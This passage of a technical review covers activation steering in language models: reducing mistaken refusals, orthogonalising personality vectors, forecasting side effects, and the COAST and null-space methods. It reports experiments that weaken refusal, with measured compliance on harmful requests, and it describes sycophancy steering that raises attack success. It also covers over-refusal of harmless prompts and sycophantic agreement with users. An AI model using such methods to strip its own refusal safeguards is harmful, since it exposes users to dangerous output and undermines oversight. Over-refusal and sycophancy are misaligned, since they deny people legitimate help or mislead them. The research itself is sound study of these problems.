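| Gemma 7B | 5.0% → 5.0% | 60.9% → 74.2% | 56.1% → 57.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.0% → 6.0% | 27.3% → 47.6% | 86.4% → 93.9% |
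| Llama 2 7B | 3.0% → 5.0% | 14.8% → 65.6% | 13.6% → 42.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 2.0% → 4.0% | 5.5% → 26.7% | 24.3% → 34.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.0% → 5.0% | 4.7% → 30.5% | 40.9% → 51.5% |

Every model answered more of the harmless questions, and MMLU accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Safety declined slightly. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests, so the increases in the table amount to at most two extra answers. On a second set of 128 harmful requests, compliance in Llama 2 7B rose from 1.6% to 5.4%. These changes are small compared with the gains on harmless questions, but they may still matter to a developer.

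In the linear model, a push along one direction only moves the threshold for refusal. Wang, Hu and colleagues added a second measurement, the activation's position along w', so that the tendency to refuse can be lowered more on one kind of prompt than on another. This can change how prompts rank by likelihood of refusal, so mistaken refusals can fall without an equal fall in warranted ones.

The projection has a simple geometric meaning if the averages for harmful prompts (H), ordinary harmless prompts (N) and wrongly refused prompts (P) are equally far apart. The cosine between r and w is then 0.5, and the corrected direction is proportional to

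P − ½·(H + N)

The vector w points from the midpoint between harmful and ordinary prompts towards the wrongly refused ones. It therefore contains whatever sets those prompts apart from both other groups, which could include the style of the OR-Bench questions as well as the mistaken refusal. The results fit this concern, since all five models gained more on OR-Bench, which supplied the examples for w, than on XSTest. Llama 3 8B had little room to improve on XSTest, though, because it already answered 86.4% of those questions.

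The parameter λ sets how much of r to remove. A value below 1 makes the model more willing to answer ambiguous questions, such as how to cut the head off a fish, but also weakens the protection for warranted refusals. No value is correct for every use, because people disagree about which borderline questions a model should answer.

Wang, Hu and colleagues also compared their projected direction with SCAN, which uses a classifier to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones that sound dangerous. Llama 2 7B answered 91.8% of the safe XSTest questions with SCAN and 85.2% with the projected direction, but it also complied with 6.5% of the unsafe ones with SCAN and none with the projected direction. Its MMLU accuracy was 40.5% with SCAN and 47.2% with the projected direction. The SCAN figures come from that method's own paper, so different test conditions may account for part of these differences.

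## Personality traits and assistant behaviours after overlap is removed

The projection fix assumes that overlap between two directions causes the side effect, so removing the overlap removes the side effect. That was largely true when Wang, Hu and colleagues separated mistaken from warranted refusals, but StyleGAN's age direction added glasses even though it was nearly orthogonal to the glasses direction. Language models allow a broader test, because researchers can steer many behaviours in the same model and measure how steering each one affects the others.

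### Five personality traits made orthogonal

Psychologists often describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and other negative emotions). *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) computed a steering direction for each trait and found considerable overlap among the directions. The cosine similarity was 0.68 between extraversion and openness, −0.55 between agreeableness and neuroticism, and only 0.04 between conscientiousness and extraversion. The average absolute value over all ten pairs was 0.39.

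Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested whether removing this overlap makes the traits independent. They used two chat models with 8 billion parameters each, one from the Llama family and one from Mistral. The strictest of their five corrections adjusts all the directions at once. If the five directions, each of length 1, form the rows of a matrix D, then G = DDᵀ is the table of their cosines, and the corrected directions are

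D' = G^(−1/2)·D

Every pair of rows in D' has a cosine of zero, because D'D'ᵀ = G^(−1/2)·G·G^(−1/2) = I.

Bhandari and colleagues steered each model up and down on one trait at a time while it answered questions from a personality questionnaire. GPT-4o-mini then rated the answers from 1 to 5 on all five traits. The table shows the size of the difference between the ratings after upward and downward steering, which can be at most 4. It lists this difference for the steered trait and for whichever other trait changed most, before and after the correction.

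| Steered trait | Llama, intended | Llama, largest side effect | Mistral, intended | Mistral, largest side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 → 2.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 | 3.3 → 3.1 | 3.3 → 2.8 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 → 2.9 | 2.9 → 2.6 | 2.2 → 2.4 | 2.0 → 2.0 |
| Extraversion | 3.0 → 3.0 | 3.1 → 2.5 | 3.1 → 3.3 | 3.3 → 3.0 |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 → 3.7 | 2.8 → 3.1 | 2.7 → 2.8 | 3.3 → 2.3 |
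| Neuroticism | 3.1 → 3.2 | 3.1 → 3.1 | 0.7 → 0.1 | 1.2 → 1.1 |

Removing the overlap shrank the largest side effects by an average of 7% in Llama and 15% in Mistral. Steering Llama towards openness still raised extraversion by 3.0 points and lowered neuroticism by 3.0, slightly more than it changed openness.

Some of the side effect should remain because the new directions, like the jointly adjusted necktie and beard vectors, are orthogonal to each other but not to the original ones. Adjusting only extraversion and openness this way would leave a cosine of 0.37 between the new extraversion direction and the old openness direction, so about half of the side effect could remain, but far more than half did.

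Another of the five corrections is a cleaner test. It takes the traits in order and projects each direction away from all the earlier ones, so the last trait's direction is projected away from all four others. With this correction, every trait's largest side effect was still at least 1.9 points in Llama and 1.5 in Mistral, so the fix failed for the last trait, whichever it was. The correction also reversed two of Llama's directions (steering towards conscientiousness, for example, lowered it by 3.0 points), but a reversed direction is still orthogonal to the others.

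These measurements are coarse. The published averages appear to cover only eight to ten answers per trait. Intended changes of about 3 points are also close to the maximum of 4, so weaker steering might have been more selective. The traits also overlap in scoring, since a judge can reasonably rate a calm and friendly answer high on agreeableness and low on neuroticism. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that steering moves the model along a broader social axis instead of along single traits. The experiment shows that orthogonal vectors are not enough to separate the traits, but it doesn't establish whether the remaining coupling comes from the model or from what the trait names mean.

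### The price of removing the overlap

The correction barely changed the strength of steering in this test. The average intended change stayed at 3.1 points in Llama and fell from 2.4 to 2.3 in Mistral. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* had reported that strict orthogonality weakened steering substantially. Its explanation was that the shared components keep the activations within the range the model normally produces.

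Bhandari and colleagues found that the text became less fluent after the correction. For openness, fluency fell from 5.0 to 4.4 with upward steering and from 3.8 to 2.8 with downward steering. They conclude that the correction removes components needed for fluent writing. However, a milder correction that left cosines as high as 0.53 produced the same drop. The scores for the uncorrected directions also came from the earlier study, so differences between the two studies could account for some of the loss.

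*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) reports more success. The goal was a chat model that is warm towards its user without being sycophantic, meaning that it doesn't simply agree with everything. The unsteered model scored 85.0 for sycophancy and 61.5 for warmth. Steering against sycophancy alone lowered sycophancy to 46.0 but also cut warmth by more than half, to 26.5. Adding the warmth vector raised warmth only to 30.0. The paper's orthogonal method raised it to 42.0 or 43.0, depending on the version, with sycophancy at 51.5.

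That is a real improvement, but it closes only about 40% of the gap to the unsteered model's warmth. Ogasawara and colleagues think the rest of the loss comes partly from an intrinsic tie between the two traits. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from orthogonality. Their method rewrites the activation h in coordinates where each steering vector is one axis, changes the coordinates, and converts the result back. Adding s to the coordinate for vector u and converting back gives h + s·u, which is ordinary steering. For the version that adds a fixed push, the gain therefore probably comes from how the method chooses the size of each push. The other version sets each coordinate to a target value, so the size of its push depends on the input.

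*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) trains the Big Five vectors one after another, so that each accounts for the shifts caused by the earlier ones. It reports nearly orthogonal vectors and independent control of several traits. Unlike correcting finished vectors, training on steered activations can also adapt to how the model responds to steering.

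Removing the right component from a steering vector can reduce its side effects. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) learned a safety-degrading component separately for each steering vector, but even the average of these components was useful. For sycophancy steering, removing the average component cut the increase in the success rate of attacks on the model from 10.6 percentage points to 4.7, while preserving the intended behaviour.

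### Side effects among 67 behaviours

Five traits are too few to show how well cosines predict side effects in general. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured 67 behaviours of AI assistants, including empathy, asking clarifying questions, explaining code and refusing risky requests. They steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B with differences of means, computed for each behaviour from about 50 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair calling for the behaviour and the other suppressing it.

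A behaviour can only change in conversations where it could appear, so the researchers used 96 prompts from six kinds of conversation, such as coding, emotional support and borderline-harmful requests. For each prompt, they generated four texts at each of five steering strengths, all within the range where the text stayed coherent. Repeating this for each of the 67 behaviours produced about 128,000 texts per model. A larger language model then scored every text on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

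For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the scores as the steering strength increased. The average slope over the prompts, Mᵢⱼ, shows how strongly steering behaviour i changes behaviour j. Multiplying it by the width wᵢ of the range of strengths gives the total change in the score:

Δᵢⱼ = wᵢ·Mᵢⱼ

Steering reliably changed the intended behaviour for 52, 52 and 47 of the 67 directions in the three models. The analysis of side effects covers only these directions. Between 33 and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, which is roughly 22 to 33 per steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Steering Gemma-3-4B to explain its policies more clearly raised its initiative by 1.09 points, the largest effect in that model. Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, although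 this check covered only six pairs of behaviours.

The side effects followed a common pattern, with a single axis explaining about 64% of the variance in each model's table of effects. Behaviours that make an answer more elaborate, such as taking initiative and giving examples, were at one end of the axis, and punchy writing and minimal answers were at the other. However, in roughly half of the significant pairs, most of the effect came from something other than this axis.

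A judge that scores longer answers higher on everything could produce such an axis by itself, so Ong and colleagues removed the relationship between length and score that they had measured in unsteered text. The judge's response to length is not the cause, because the axis still explained 71 to 76% of the variance in the rebuilt tables. A second judge from another model family agreed closely with the first. Agreement with people is less certain, since a human rater's ordering of the texts met the researchers' standard on only four of 15 behaviours.

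### Why a cosine cannot predict opposite effects

Cosine similarity is symmetric, so a forecast based only on the cosine between directions A and B must predict the same effect of A on B as of B on A. Ong and colleagues measured both effects and found that they had opposite signs in 18 to 26% of the pairs where both were significant. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. These reversals are unlikely to be noise, because when the researchers randomly split the prompts into halves, both signs stayed the same in both halves for 95 to 100% of the pairs.

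Unequal sensitivity can't explain this. In PGGAN, it made the two side effects within a pair differ in size, but both had the same sign as the cosine.

Opposite signs are possible because the steering direction for a behaviour need not be the direction along which the model reads it. Let dᵢ be the steering direction for behaviour i, and let gⱼ be the gradient of behaviour j's score, the direction in which that score rises fastest. For a small push, the effect of i on j is

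Mᵢⱼ = gⱼ·dᵢ

The cosine compares dᵢ with dⱼ and leaves out gⱼ altogether. An invented example with two dimensions shows what can happen:

- thoroughness has the steering direction (1, 0) and the gradient (1, −0.4)
- uncertainty disclosure has the steering direction (0, 1) and the gradient (0.5, 1)

One step along each steering direction raises its own behaviour by 1. A step towards thoroughness also raises uncertainty disclosure by 0.5, while a step towards uncertainty disclosure lowers thoroughness by 0.4. The two directions are orthogonal, so the projection fix changes nothing. Subtracting half a step of uncertainty disclosure from each step of thoroughness would cancel the side effect and raise thoroughness by 1.2. The same correction, based on measured score changes, might also remove StyleGAN's unwanted glasses.

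The overlap can also change from layer to layer. *ORBIT* (2026) found that the directions for the same two attributes could be nearly orthogonal at one layer and strongly opposed at another. Vectors made orthogonal at the steered layer may therefore interfere at later layers.

Cosines predicted side effects poorly in Ong and colleagues' tests, even apart from the opposite signs. For behaviours left out of the fit, the plain cosine explained 6%, 1% and 19% of the variance in the three models. The best of several refined versions explained 22%, 23% and 19%, but the researchers could identify it only after measuring the side effects. A symmetric measure could in principle do better, because the symmetric part of the table accounts for about 60 to 65% of its total squared size. That figure is too high, since it includes each behaviour's effect on itself. Asymmetry limits how well a cosine can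 predict side effects, but most of the shortfall has some other cause.

Developers sometimes check whether a steering vector might weaken safety by measuring its cosine similarity with the refusal direction. In these models, that similarity had no positive correlation with the measured effect on refusal, so a low value is not evidence that a vector is safe. This is consistent with the *SteeringSafety* experiments, in which side effects differed greatly between models given the same kind of steering examples.

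Cosines are more informative about whether a vector will produce its intended effect. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that steering works better when the differences between individual training examples point in similar directions. The distance between the positive and negative examples is less useful. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) found that it had essentially no correlation (−0.045) with steering success across 50 behaviours.

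A measure that takes account of the model's output can predict steering much better. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) applied the model's final output step directly to activations from earlier layers and recorded how often this gave the right next word. Across 24 simple concepts and five models, the best accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the strength of the steering effect. This result concerns the intended effect on a single word, but like the gradient formula, it supports the conclusion that the effect of a push depends on how later layers use it.

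### Forecasting side effects before steering

Ong and colleagues turned this idea into a forecast that requires no steering. They first had the judge score between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary texts from each model. From the activations for these texts they fitted two things:

- a linear probe rⱼ for each behaviour, which predicts the judge's score from the activation four or five layers after the steered one
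- a matrix W, the propagation map, which predicts the activation at that later layer from the activation at the steered layer

If steering adds dᵢ at the earlier layer, the map predicts that the later activation will change by W·dᵢ. The probe then converts this change into a change in behaviour j:

predicted effect of i on j = ⟨W·dᵢ, rⱼ⟩

The angle brackets stand for the dot product. The forecast uses a steering direction for one behaviour and a probe for the other, so swapping i and j can change its size and sign. Because the second behaviour needs only a probe, it can be one for which nobody has found a working steering direction. Wᵀrⱼ is an estimate of gⱼ in the gradient formula.

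The table shows how well different methods ranked a behaviour's side effects without any data on those effects. The numbers are average rank correlations, and the last row gives the highest value that measurement noise would allow.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Cosine adjusted for the spread of the activations | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
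| Probe without the map | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Probe with the map | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Highest possible | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Adding the map improves the forecasts in all three models, but they are still far from the ceiling. They order 58 to 62% of pairs of side effects correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The comparison leaves out behaviours that the probes couldn't reliably detect in ordinary text.

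The forecast is more useful for predicting whether a behaviour will increase or decrease. Among the tenth of side effects that it predicted to be largest, it got the sign right in 68 to 78% of cases, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The plain cosine got 66 to 75% right on its own top tenth. Although the forecast is clearly better than the cosine at ranking side effects, the difference between them in predicting the sign of the largest ones was not statistically reliable in any of the models.

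The forecast is also not the best way to find the largest side effects. Some behaviours change easily whatever a researcher steers, so a behaviour's average change under other steering directions better predicts how large its side effect will be. Calculating that average requires measurements from earlier steering experiments, which the forecast was meant to make unnecessary.

Most of the error comes from the probes. When Ong and colleagues replaced the map's prediction with the actual change in the activation after steering, the rank correlations became 0.33, 0.45 and 0.34, so only Gemma-3-12B improved. When they refitted the probes to the measured effects of other steering directions, the correlations rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. A probe fitted to ordinary text can rely on anything that usually accompanies a behaviour, and steering may change those cues without changing the behaviour.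 A linear readout can therefore predict side effects fairly well, but fitting it requires many steering experiments.

### Whether correlated data explains the coupling

Personality vectors probably overlap partly because of the models' training texts. *PERSONA* (2026) found a positive cosine between the directions for "nervous" and "careless", and suggests that this is because texts often describe anxious people as inattentive. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it by changing the training texts.

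The side effects of steering do not simply reproduce how behaviours occur together in the models' ordinary answers. Ong and colleagues scored unsteered texts on the same 67 behaviours and found that the strongest common axis explained only 8.6 to 10% of the variance, compared with about 64% under steering. The behaviours also ranked differently on the steered and unsteered axes, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27.

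This does not rule out correlated data as a cause, because a chat model's answers are not its training data. Developers train such models to answer in a fairly uniform style, which could hide associations learned earlier. The examples used to compute the vectors are another possible source. Suppose that prompts calling for a behaviour usually also call for a more elaborate answer than the prompts suppressing it. Each steering direction then has the form

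dᵢ = uᵢ + eᵢ·ℓ

where uᵢ is specific to the behaviour, ℓ is a shared direction for elaboration, and eᵢ is how much of it the prompts for behaviour i introduced. By the gradient formula, the effect of steering i on behaviour j is

gⱼ·dᵢ = gⱼ·uᵢ + eᵢ·(gⱼ·ℓ)

The last term multiplies one number for the steered behaviour by another for the affected behaviour. A table of such products has exactly one axis, much like the one Ong and colleagues found. A behaviour's position on that axis as a source of side effects also correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with how much longer the answers became when that behaviour was steered.

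Skewed examples could explain this, but a link within the model between these behaviours and elaboration would explain it equally well. Matching the prompts in each pair for elaboration and then steering again would separate the two explanations. If the axis shrank, the examples would be the cause, and projecting out ℓ should also help. The many side effects that don't follow the axis would remain.

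Some overlap is unavoidable if a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) points out that this applies even to logically independent concepts, because a d-dimensional space has at most d mutually orthogonal directions.

Training a model to have one trait also changes its other traits, as steering does. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) found that the resulting correlations between traits partly resemble those in people, which suggests that the models learned some of them from human text. The effects were only partly symmetric: the effect of training trait A on trait B correlated with the reverse effect at 0.56 under reinforcement learning, but at only 0.18 under training on example answers. Much of the change from training on example answers was the same whichever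 trait was chosen, so that part can't reflect a correlation between the chosen trait and the others.

### Asking for a style

Side effects also arise when a user asks for a style, without any steering vector. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prompted three models to adopt, one at a time, 12 styles that researchers commonly request from chatbots, such as friendly, concise and expert. They generated 12,200 messages in all. One of the three models, Qwen3-8B, also judged whether each styled answer or a neutral one showed more of a given style. A win rate of 50% for the styled answers would mean no effect.

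Answers to prompts for a concise style won only 25.6% of comparisons for expertise and 23.2% for helpfulness. Some effects were asymmetric here too. Asking for expertise made answers seem more efficient (a 66.0% win rate), but asking for efficiency made them seem less expert. Answer length also differed between styles, much as it did between the behaviours on Ong and colleagues' main axis. Prompts for an engaging or outgoing style usually produced longer answers, and prompts for a concise or efficient style usually produced shorter ones.

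Prompting doesn't use a difference of means, so skewed steering examples can't cause these effects. The model may have learned the associations, or the styles may overlap in meaning. For example, a short answer has less room to demonstrate expertise, and changing the steering vector wouldn't alter that.

Cho and colleagues tried to restore the lost style by adding a steering vector for it. The table shows the win rates of the requested style and the affected style before and after they added it.

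| Requested style | Affected style | Requested style, win rate | Affected style, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Expert | 81% → 37% | 28% → 66% |
| Efficient | Helpful | 53% → 32% | 29% → 94% |
| Curious | Empathetic | 82% → 94% | 44% → 82% |
| Engaging | Impartial | 98% → 95% | 30% → 47% |
| Polite | Efficient | 70% → 96% | 44% → 46% |

Restoring expertise undid the original request for concision, making the answers less concise than neutral ones. Asking for both styles in the prompt reduced concision less, but still lowered its win rate to 48%. Curiosity and empathy were compatible, however, and the added vector increased both. A second vector can therefore cancel the side effect in some pairs of attributes, but other pairs may involve a real trade-off.

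The size of these effects depends on the model. GPT-5-mini showed only weak side effects on task-oriented requests, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B showed strong ones. Cho and colleagues tried the corrections only on Qwen3-8B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so the trade-offs may be milder in larger models. They also tested only single short replies and used no human raters.

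## Steering vectors computed to protect other directions

The projection fix protects only listed attributes, and nobody can list every behaviour that steering might disturb. A more general approach is to assign a penalty to every possible change in the activation, then look for the lowest-penalty change that has the intended effect.

### The cheapest push

Let w be the direction that reads the target attribute, so that adding δ to the activation changes the reading by w·δ. A matrix M sets the cost of the change, and the problem is to

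minimise δᵀMδ subject to w·δ = c

At the minimum, no small adjustment that keeps w·δ fixed can lower the cost. The gradient of the cost, 2Mδ, must therefore be parallel to w. This makes δ a multiple of M⁻¹w, and the condition w·δ = c determines which multiple:

δ = c·M⁻¹w / (wᵀM⁻¹w)

If every direction is equally costly, M is the identity matrix and δ is a multiple of w, as in ordinary steering.

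Suppose the target reading is the sum of two coordinates, so w = (1, 1), and the user wants to raise it by 1. Four other features lie along the first coordinate and one lies along the second. The total squared change in these features is 4δ₁² + δ₂², so M = diag(4, 1). The plain shift (0.5, 0.5) gives a total squared change of 1.25. The formula gives the shift (0.2, 0.8), which raises the target by the same amount but reduces the total squared change to 0.8.

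Raising the cost of the first coordinate from 4 to 99 changes the best shift to (0.01, 0.99). As the cost grows without limit, the shift approaches (0, 1), which is also what the projection fix gives when it protects the first coordinate. For any protected direction v of length 1, setting M = I + K·vvᵀ gives

M⁻¹w = w − [K/(1 + K)]·(w·v)·v

The example with diag(4, 1) has K = 3 and removes 75% of the overlap with v. An infinite K removes all of it, so the projection fix is the special case in which the listed directions have an infinite penalty and all others have the same finite penalty. A finite K gives a partial projection, like a λ below 1 in Wang, Hu and colleagues' correction for mistaken refusals.

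### Estimating the cost from activations

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define collateral damage as the average squared change in the activation's overlap with other features. If h is the activation before steering, x the activation afterwards and f the direction of a non-target feature, then

damage = E[(f·(x − h))²] = (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h), where Σ = E[ffᵀ]

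Σ serves as M. Even if every feature matters equally, a push of a given size does more damage in some directions than in others, because a push towards a cluster of similar features changes them all at once. If the features are spread evenly over all directions, the damage depends only on the size of the push. Adding a plain vector is the best choice only under an assumption like this.

Since nobody can list all the features, Nguyen and colleagues estimate Σ from ordinary activations. They collect activations for 100,000 tokens of C4, a corpus of web text, scale each activation h to length 1, and average hhᵀ. The resulting Σ gives a direction a large penalty if ordinary activations have large components along it. They also considered using features from a sparse autoencoder, but this would require a good autoencoder for every layer and ignore features that are active together.

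Their method, COAST, also keeps the activation's length fixed, because changing the length can itself disrupt the model. With h and the steering direction d scaled to length 1, the problem is to

minimise (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h) subject to |x| = 1 and d·x = α

where α is the desired cosine between the steered activation and d. Without the length condition, the solution is the general formula with M = Σ, w = d and c = α − d·h. With it, there is usually no simple formula, so the algorithm works in steps:

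1. Rotate h in the plane that contains h and d until its cosine with d is α. This rotation, known as Slerp, is already the best answer if all directions cost the same.
2. Compute the gradient of the damage, 2Σ(x − h), and remove the parts that would change the length or the cosine.
3. Move x against the remaining gradient, along the surface where both conditions hold.
4. Restore the activation's original length.

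Nguyen and colleagues prove that repeating steps 2 and 3 in infinitely small moves leads to the best solution. In their experiments, they took only one larger step to save computation. With their settings, this step removes roughly 60% of the shift along the most heavily penalized direction, but only about 6% along a direction penalized one tenth as much. The result therefore stays close to Slerp in most directions.

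### Correlated attributes and the estimated cost

In the toy model, suppose that age and glasses have correlation r in both the reference text and the steering examples, and that the noise has variance q. The difference of means is then u + r·v. Without the length condition, the push with the smallest penalty is a multiple of Σ⁻¹(u + r·v), which is the least-squares probe from the start of this report. The penalty matrix therefore removes part of the contamination from the correlated attribute.

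If balanced examples have already produced the clean direction u, the same cost matrix creates a side effect. The cheapest push is now proportional to

(1 + q)·u − r·v

At r = 0.5 and q = 1, ageing a face removes glasses, with a ratio of −0.25. Typical activations in the reference text combine age with glasses, so lowering glasses partly cancels the change in overlap with those activations. Damage is defined as an average over separate features, but the estimate from activations also depends on how features occur together. A cost matrix built from separate features would not have this effect.

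Weighting the penalty by Σ also favours unusual activations. If Σ = diag(4, 1) comes from activations that average zero, the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 2 and the second a standard deviation of 1. The plain shift (0.5, 0.5) moves the second coordinate by half a standard deviation, while the shift with the lower penalty, (0.2, 0.8), moves it by 0.8 of one. A researcher who wanted to keep the activation within its normal range would use Σ⁻¹ instead, which penalises shifts more in directions where activations vary little. This may be one reason why Sadeghi and Becker found that steering towards the difference of means usually worked better than steering towards the probe.

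### Steering success and accuracy

Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST by weakening refusal in four chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured success as the share of harmful requests the steered model complied with. They measured accuracy on tinyBenchmarks, which reduces six standard tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, to 100 examples each.

At equal success rates, COAST's accuracy was up to 20% higher than that of plain vector addition. Angular Steering, which rotates activations within one fixed plane, preserved accuracy but had a success rate up to 30% lower than COAST's. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the cost matrix, because COAST also preserves the activation's length and scales α by each activation's existing overlap with d. This scaling means that tokens unrelated to refusal barely move. Slerp shares both features, so comparing COAST with Slerp is more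 informative. The table shows averages over a range of steering strengths.

| Model | Success, Slerp | Success, COAST | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |

The differences are small and mixed. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that Slerp does better in some cases because COAST's single step was too large. But accuracy on GSM8K rose in all four models, by 0.3 to 2.3 percentage points, so the cost matrix may help preserve mathematical reasoning. Still, most of COAST's advantage over plain addition seems to come from what it shares with Slerp.

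Across runs of plain addition and COAST at different strengths in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the correlation between collateral damage and accuracy was below −0.9 on all six benchmarks. Stronger steering increases the damage and tends to lower accuracy, so many other measures that grow with strength would show a similar correlation. For plain addition with strength s, the damage is s²·dᵀΣd, a fixed multiple of the squared length of the added vector, so the unweighted length would predict accuracy just as well within those runs.

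The correlation supports using collateral damage as a warning that a push has become too strong. Researchers would have to compare pushes of equal length that cause different amounts of damage to show that the weighting matters. The benchmarks also mostly test knowledge and reasoning, but Siu and colleagues found the largest side effects in social behaviours and moral judgements.

### Leaving ordinary prompts alone

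Null-space steering protects a set of prompts instead of a set of directions. *AlphaSteer* uses it to strengthen refusal with a push that depends on the activation:

h' = h + λ·Δh

The matrix Δ should turn the activations of harmful prompts into the refusal direction r and those of ordinary prompts into zero. The researchers construct it in four steps:

1. They collect the last-token activations of ordinary prompts as the columns of a matrix H.
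2. They find the null space of H, the directions at right angles to all these activations. It consists of the eigenvectors of HHᵀ with eigenvalue zero.
3. They write Δ = A·P, where P projects onto the null space. Since PH = 0, the push on the sampled prompts is zero whatever A is.
4. They fit A by regularised least squares, so that Δh is close to r for 2,000 harmful prompts.

In an invented example with three coordinates, ordinary activations use only the first two, while harmful ones also have a value of 2 on the third. P keeps the third coordinate, and the fit multiplies it by about half. A harmful prompt then receives the full push r, a prompt with a value of 1 there receives half of it, and an ordinary prompt receives none.

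Because the target is the same r for every harmful prompt, the solution always has the form

Δh = (k·Ph)·r

for some fitted vector k. The strength of the push varies, but its direction is always that of r. Null-space steering is thus a form of gated steering in which the gate opens gradually, and like other gates it leaves any correlated attribute in r.

When varied prompts outnumber the dimensions, H usually has no exact null space. The researchers therefore treat the 60% of directions with the smallest eigenvalues as null, about 2,458 of the 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. As a result, steering still shifts the activations of ordinary prompts slightly. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same constraint to models that also take images.

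### Results on harmless prompts

The table compares null-space steering with adding the refusal vector to every prompt. XSTest again measures over-refusal, and MATH contains competition problems.

| Model and method | XSTest questions answered | MATH accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unsteered | 92.4% | 45% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed vector | 4.0% | 37% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, null-space | 91.2% | 46% | 84% |
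| Qwen2.5 7B, unsteered | 97.2% | 67% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fixed vector | 71.6% | 2% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, null-space | 95.6% | 65% | 95% |
| Gemma 2 9B, unsteered | 82.0% | 44% | 79% |
| Gemma 2 9B, fixed vector | 6.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, null-space | 79.2% | 43% | 79% |

Null-space steering avoided nearly all the harm that the fixed vector caused. It also raised the average refusal rate for disguised harmful requests from 21% to 97% in Qwen and from 25% to 98% in Gemma. The mathematics scores come from 100 questions per test, so a difference of one or two points means little.

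*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) proposes a competing method that sets the steering strength separately for each token. It reports that this method balances steering and MMLU accuracy better than *AlphaSteer* on three models, with the largest gap on Qwen 2.5 7B. Each study favours its own method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

### Dependence on the sampled prompts

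*PatchBench* (2026) explains that the push vanishes for harmless prompts whose activations are weighted sums of the sampled activations. Nothing guarantees this for a new kind of prompt. *AlphaSteer* sampled 10,000 prompts from Alpaca, 4,000 from Coconot (a dataset about when models should not comply), and 900 mathematics problems.

Leaving out the mathematics problems made little difference. GSM8K accuracy fell from 95% to 91% in Qwen, but stayed at 84% in Llama and fell by one point in Gemma. The other prompts covered most of the directions found in mathematics activations. On average, 92% of the squared length of a mathematics activation lay within the protected directions, compared with 97% when the sample included mathematics.

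The size of the sample mattered much more. With 3,000 prompts instead of the full set, the share of XSTest questions that Llama answered fell from 91.2% to 58%, and MATH accuracy fell from 46% to 37%. Performance on harmless prompts was even worse with 1,000 prompts, although the constraint is then easy to satisfy. The activations of 1,000 prompts span at most 1,000 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions, so at least 3,096 dimensions are exactly null. The push can therefore be zero for every sampled prompt and still damage the answers to new ones.

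Choosing what share of directions to treat as null involves a similar trade-off. Raising it from 60% to 99% in Llama increased the average refusal rate for disguised harmful requests from about 92% to 99%, but cut GSM8K accuracy from 84% to 33%.

### Costs that the steered layer does not show

COAST also depends on the sample used to estimate Σ. If two features have equally large effects on the activation, but one is active in half the tokens and the other in one in a thousand, the common one adds 500 times as much to Σ. COAST therefore protects the rare feature much less, however important it is. Web text probably contains few situations in which a chatbot has to refuse or could flatter a user, so an estimate from C4 may give refusal and flattery little protection. Nguyen and colleagues note that researchers can choose a different corpus or give some features more weight, but this again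 requires deciding in advance what to protect.

Both methods also measure activations only at the steered layer. COAST would barely penalize a push along a direction in which ordinary activations vary little, even though later layers may amplify that push into a large effect on the output. Similarly, even a small push left over from null-space steering on an ordinary prompt can affect the output if later layers are sensitive to r.

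*FishBack* (2026) addresses this problem with a cost matrix that measures how far the push moves the model's prediction, but otherwise solves the same kind of constrained problem. It also traces the target concept back from later in the network to the steered layer, so both w and M reflect the layers in between. These calculations approximate the effects of small pushes and can miss some effects of strong ones.
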